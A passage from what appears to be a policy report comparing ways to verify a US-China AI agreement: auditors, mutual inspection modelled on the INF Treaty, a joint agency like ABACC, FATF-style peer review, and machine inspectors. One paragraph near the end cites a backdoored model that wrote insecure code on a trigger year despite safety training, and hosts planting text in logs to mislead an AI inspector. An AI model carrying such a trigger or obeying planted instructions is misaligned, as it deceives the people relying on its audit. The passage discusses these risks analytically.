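Training logs could go to a reading room in the same way, but someone would still have to count the chips at the data centre. American records could not easily go to Hong Kong, because US export law has treated the city like the rest of China since 2020. Each country might instead choose the reading room for its own records, provided the auditors picked the files.

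### Private auditors on the four criteria

| Criterion | Non-profit evaluators | Accounting and certification firms |
|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Partial pass. Strong on models' behaviour, with no published record of auditing a whole data centre | Partial pass. Able to count chips and compare records, but not to judge a training run |
| Perceived neutrality | Fail in Beijing for American evaluators, and in Washington for Chinese ones | Doubtful. They work in both countries and need both governments' goodwill |
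| Security against espionage | Unproven. Small organisations would face national intelligence services | Unproven. Large networks have many offices and staff to protect |
| Legal authority | Fail. Access depends on contracts with the companies | Fail alone. A law could require companies to admit them, as it does for financial audits |

Both groups would struggle to keep intelligence services out. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. Large firms are vulnerable too. Deloitte disclosed in 2017 that hackers had got into its email system.

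Staff nationality is a problem whichever firm the governments choose. The accounting networks consist of separate national firms, and PwC's Chinese and American firms have different owners and obey different laws. Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, so Washington would distrust the Chinese firm's staff. American courts and agencies can demand records from the American firm. A German or Swiss certification company would look more neutral, but local employees would probably do much of its inspecting in China.

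### A matched pair of American and Chinese auditors

The governments could appoint one auditor from each country. METR or an American accounting firm might inspect American data centres while a Chinese counterpart inspected Chinese ones, using the same procedures. Each country's secrets would stay with people who already live under that country's laws, and export and secrecy rules would cause fewer problems. But each government could threaten the auditor inspecting its own data centres, so neither government would believe the certificates it received about the other.

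Sending both auditors to every site would make the findings more credible but would put Chinese staff inside American laboratories. The two auditors might also disagree, as the four neutral nations' inspectors did in Korea.

The arrangement in Hong Kong suggests a better design. Each national auditor would inspect sites at home, and a small international team would re-examine some of its work without warning, choosing the files itself. If each country had ten data centres, the auditors would issue 80 certificates a year. If four of those were false, a team that picked eight at random would have about a 35% chance of picking at least one false certificate, and a team that picked 40 would have about a 94% chance. The team would need to see raw chip records and visit some sites, because an auditor willing to sign a false certificate could also forge the working papers behind it.

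## Would mutual inspection or a joint agency work better?

The candidates so far are all third parties, but rival states have seldom relied on one to verify their agreements. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, each sent its own inspectors to the other's bases and factories. If mutual inspection worked for nuclear weapons, Washington and Beijing may not need an outside certifier.

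### What 33 treaties show

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who proposed the agency with automatic challenge inspections, also counted how often states inspect each other. They took 99 compliance mechanisms from an Uppsala University database, covering 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They recorded whether inspectors came from the parties themselves, an organisation the treaty created, or an existing organisation.

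Bilateral treaties relied on mutual inspection 95% of the time and on an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time, partly because mutual visits are much easier to arrange between two countries than among a hundred. If every mechanism counts as either bilateral or multilateral, the only whole numbers that fit these percentages are 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms using an institution and 18 of 38 multilateral ones.

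A US-China agreement would be bilateral, so the pattern points to mutual inspection, but it is weak evidence that a third party would fail. The percentages reflect what negotiators chose, not how well it worked, and three cases are too few to judge by. The 61 bilateral mechanisms also aren't independent choices, because one treaty can contain several and Washington and Moscow signed most of the major bilateral treaties.

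Those two governments could also check a good deal from orbit. All ten clauses in the data that protect satellites and similar surveillance from interference come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven that forbid concealment. A satellite can count missile silos but can't see what a chip is computing. (The analysis came out of a two-day research workshop in April 2026, so it is a quick first look at the data.)

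Mutual inspection and inspection by a joint agency have worked about equally well in nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed international inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, mutual inspection between Washington and Moscow, and sensor networks that detect nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system of each type had no known major failure and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker early versions did fail. For example, the IAEA's older inspections focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones.

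### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It let each side keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one factory in the other country. American inspectors lived beside a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week.

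Votkinsk was the harder case. The plant had made the banned SS-20 missile, and the permitted SS-25 that it still assembled had a similar-looking stage. The inspectors worked from outside the fence:

1. The plant had to send anything large enough to hold a banned missile out through one gate, and declare beforehand whether it contained one.
2. The inspectors measured the vehicle and let it go if it was too small.
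3. If it carried a large missile, an X-ray machine called CargoScan measured the second stage, which showed whether the missile was an SS-20.
4. Up to eight times a year, the inspectors could have a canister opened and look inside.

In March 1990 this routine broke down because Soviet officials had not accepted the operating procedures for CargoScan. A railcar with a missile waited at the gate for eight days under American observation before the plant took it away without a scan. Two more railcars followed the same day. The Americans had used their right to look inside a canister, and the US secretary of state protested to Moscow. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes. The scanner was working by the end of the month. The inspections survived because the treaty provided a second way to check and both governments wanted to settle the dispute.

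Even at its best, mutual inspection depended on each side also spying on the other. Monitoring at the gates ended on 31 May 2001, according to DTRA, the Pentagon agency that had taken over the American inspections. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, it relied on its own intelligence because no inspectors had been at the gates for 13 years.

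### Why an AI laboratory is harder to inspect

The inspectors at Votkinsk learned little beyond what they came to check, because the treaty's annex already listed the missiles' dimensions and measuring a stage did not reveal how the guidance system worked. This kind of verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for identifying a dangerous AI model.

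Inspectors at the gate could also miss a model, because it can be sent out over a network, carried out in someone's pocket, or run inside the building. They could not sign the test certificate either, since it concerns what happened inside. AI Frontiers would station inspectors inside the companies, where they could question engineers and examine the hardware. These inspectors would learn far more than the Americans at Votkinsk did, including information unrelated to the agreement, such as customers' data.

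Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to threaten the inspected state's security, and often no method does both. In AI, the work an inspector would need to see to confirm compliance is often also worth stealing.

Chips are an exception, because inspectors could count them without seeing any code. The 32,000 chips needed to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in three months would fill about 4,000 servers. American inspectors at a gate in Guizhou and Chinese inspectors at a gate in Texas could count the crates of servers going in and out. They would first need to go inside once to count the chips already there, as Scher and Thiergart suggest.

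Verification mistakes also mattered less under the INF Treaty. In 1987 each side had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance. War on the Rocks similarly argues that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If one hidden AI project could produce a lasting monopoly, missing it would matter much more.

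The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, raises a more basic objection. It argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law will make American companies comply, and compares this to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War. If it is right about Beijing's intentions, that is a good reason to reject unverified promises, but less of a reason to reject inspections by Americans, who don't depend on Chinese courts. The German example is still a useful warning, because Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, where the Allied inspectors could not go. The INF Treaty closed that gap by covering missile sites in allied countries such as Belgium and East Germany, and an AI agreement would have to cover data centres that either country's companies rent abroad.

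### Argentina and Brazil's joint agency

Argentina and Brazil both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, to check. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how it works:

- Each country appoints two of the four members of the governing commission.
- Six Argentines and six Brazilians make up the secretariat. The two top posts alternate between the countries every year.
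- About a hundred inspectors work part-time. Most of the year they have ordinary jobs in their countries' nuclear industries.
- Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones.

ABACC's inspectors carried out 112 inspections in 2024, which took 543 working days, including visits to check plant designs. They carried out 119 in 2025, according to ABACC's website.

The IAEA acts as a second inspector under an agreement between the two countries and the two agencies, in force since 1994. The agencies inspect together and share some cameras, but the IAEA takes its own measurements. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, one of the agreement's principles is that each agency should draw its own conclusions. If ABACC's four commissioners disagreed, the IAEA could still report. This is a large improvement on the Korean armistice commission,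 which made no finding when its members split two against two.

Adding a second inspector does not prevent disputes over secrets. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels to protect their design, and the IAEA accepted limited access only after months of dispute.

Washington and Beijing could copy the structure but would struggle to staff it the same way. An engineer from Alibaba who spent a week reading OpenAI's training logs would learn things very valuable to Alibaba, even without intending to steal them. The joint agency would need full-time inspectors who had left the industry, or inspectors who only counted chips.

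The politics were also easier in South America. The presidents of Argentina and Brazil had toured each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, before ABACC existed, so the agency strengthened ties that were already forming. A US-China version would still need an equivalent of the IAEA as its second inspector, so the two countries would again have to find a third party.

### Peer review, as in banking

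Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard, thinks nuclear arms control is the wrong model because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure. She would instead copy the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), where she chaired the group on risks. The FATF sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The United States helped found it in 1989, and China joined in 2007.

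The FATF uses peer review. A team of experts from several member countries reads a government's documents, then visits the country to interview officials and companies. All members discuss the team's report before adopting it. The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on a public list, and banks elsewhere then examine payments from those countries more closely.

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, proposes the AI version. Governments would agree on norms for the risks they all worry about, and public-private panels would judge whether companies and states met them. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, while the rest would face rising costs. She considers a US-China understanding essential but would back it with a wider coalition such as the G20.

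In September, Wagman (2026) added in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries should agree on early warning signs, such as a jump in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself. When the signs appeared, the countries would slow or stop specified development work. She accepts that verification cannot be perfect and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that complying makes sense.

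Peer review would go further than anything Washington has suggested. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, Washington had raised the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information.

But the FATF examines whether a country's laws and supervisors work, not whether a particular bank laundered money last month. It is also slow. *Opening the Door*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, says assessors plan to visit Britain in June 2027. Their last visit was in 2018, and about 37 quarterly test certificates would fall due between the two visits.

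The reviewers are not full-time inspectors either. RUSI's *It's Time to Reform and Refocus the Financial Action Task Force* says they fit the work into evenings and weekends, may take part in only one evaluation, and then see governments politicise the final decision. It recommends that an independent panel hear from both the reviewers and the country they assessed.

Pressure on a great power has limits too. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating because it let people hide behind anonymous companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF has never put the United States or China on its public lists.

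Peer review would suit the narrower job of checking national auditors. If each country audited its own data centres, foreign experts could visit every year or two to examine whether the auditors had enough staff and access, and whether anyone had overruled them.

### An inspector that both sides build

A machine, rather than a person, could examine the files and report only an agreed result, as information barriers do for nuclear warheads. The idea has support in both countries. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, from a Tsinghua University research centre, Dong favours records that show any tampering and argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a short list of claims for outsiders to check and withhold everything else, including the test questions.

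Shih and colleagues distinguish verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and treat the three as complementary. That seems wise, because mathematical proofs have so far taken many times more computing than the work they verify, which makes them impractical for a whole frontier training run.

The two sides could build the machine together, but each would distrust the other's chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* also warns that cooperation between rivals carries risks, and engineers who design a machine together will learn something about each other's methods.

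One draft design avoids shared electronics. A piece of glass splits the light in the data centre's outgoing fibre-optic cable, giving each side an identical copy of the data to process on its own computer. The inspectors' computer may send out only digital fingerprints of the data, and the host checks each message before it leaves. If the inspectors want to audit one of a model's answers, computers from both sides repeat the calculation in a sealed room, and only a signed verdict leaves the room.

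This is the closest equivalent to a Votkinsk gate for data, but it works best when a model is answering users. During training, chips across the whole site constantly exchange data, so repeating one part of the work could take up most of the data centre.

An AI system could also act as the inspector. It could read a company's training logs as a human expert would, report "true" or "false", and then have its memory erased. But the system would be hard to trust. Engineers can take a radiation detector apart to check it, but methods for reading a neural network's inner workings don't yet give evidence that all AI experts would accept, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write insecure code whenever its instructions mentioned a certain year, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior.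 A host could also plant text in its logs to mislead the AI inspector, much as hidden instructions misled agents in the Network's tests. For now, an AI inspector could pick out suspicious records for people to examine, but it should not make the final decision.

### Dividing the work

| Criterion | Mutual inspection | Joint agency with a second inspector | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Pass. Each government can send its own experts | Pass, if the agency can recruit them | Partial pass. Good for judging national auditors, too slow for training runs |
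| Perceived neutrality | Not needed for inspectors' reports to their own government, but the other side may reject them | Possible, if both accept the second inspector | Doubtful. Governments bargain over the result |
| Security against espionage | Fail for code and models. Pass for counting chips | Fail for code and models if each side's citizens read the other's | Pass if reviewers see only the auditors' procedures |
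| Legal authority | Needs an agreement and new laws, though each side can retaliate if the other shuts it out | Needs a treaty and new laws | Weak. Reviewers come by consent |

Mutual inspection works well where inspectors would see few secrets, so the governments could use it there and leave more sensitive inspections to a third party, which is most useful in those cases. The nuclear test ban offers a precedent for dividing the work. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* provides for monitoring stations, which countries host, and a separate data centre in Vienna, which processes the readings. Each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

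For AI, each government's inspectors could count the other's chips, and both could check the measuring equipment. Switzerland could host a laboratory to rerun samples of the training. Independent evaluators, whom both governments pay equally, could run the agreed safety tests. The ITU could keep the records, which would contain only fingerprints and results.

Suppose a company in Guizhou has 100,000 chips and wants to start a 29-day run above 10^26 operations. Its test certificate would go through six stages:

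| Stage | Who does it | How a government could block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take sample devices apart and approve the rest | Both governments | Either rejects every design |
| 2. Count the chips and watch the gate | American inspectors | China refuses visas or objects to each inspector |
| 3. Deposit a fingerprint of the planned run with the ITU | The company | China declares the plan a state secret |
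| 4. Test the company's latest model in a sealed room at the site | The evaluators | China denies access to the model, or Washington forbids American evaluators to take weapons-related questions to China |
| 5. Record fingerprints of the work during the run | The approved devices | China has the devices switched off for "repairs" |
| 6. Repeat random samples of the training | The Swiss laboratory | China refuses to let saved copies of the model leave, or Washington restricts the chips the laboratory needs |

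Chinese inspectors would do the counting at a data centre in Texas. The president could refuse them on national security grounds, and the owner could demand a warrant.

The ITU would then apply a fixed rule. Any proven violation makes the answer "false", any missing stage makes it "we could not tell", and only a complete set of good results makes it "true". The ITU would not have to judge anything, though the governments would still need a way to settle disputes about the results.

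The sixth stage is the most likely to be blocked, because repeating a piece of training requires a saved copy of the model. The Swiss staff could instead work in the sealed room in Guizhou, which would keep the weights in China but leave the building under Chinese control.

Even if everyone acts in good faith, more stages mean more delays. If each of the six stages goes smoothly 95% of the time, all six go smoothly about 74% of the time (0.95^6), and roughly one certificate in four would read "we could not tell".

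Dividing the work also protects secrets, because no single body sees everything, but it does less to prevent cheating. A government that wants a false certificate has to corrupt only the body that checks the fact it is hiding. ABACC and the IAEA reduce that danger by checking the same nuclear material separately. An AI agreement could have a second laboratory repeat some of the Swiss work and a mixed team recount the chips at a few randomly chosen sites.

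Mutual inspection also lets each government retaliate if the other obstructs its inspectors, which a certifier cannot do. If Beijing turned American inspectors away in Guizhou, Washington could turn Chinese inspectors away in Texas. But a minor visa dispute could then stop inspections in both countries. To prevent that, the agreement could limit each side to one refusal for each refusal by the other, and keep the cameras and measuring devices at both sites running.
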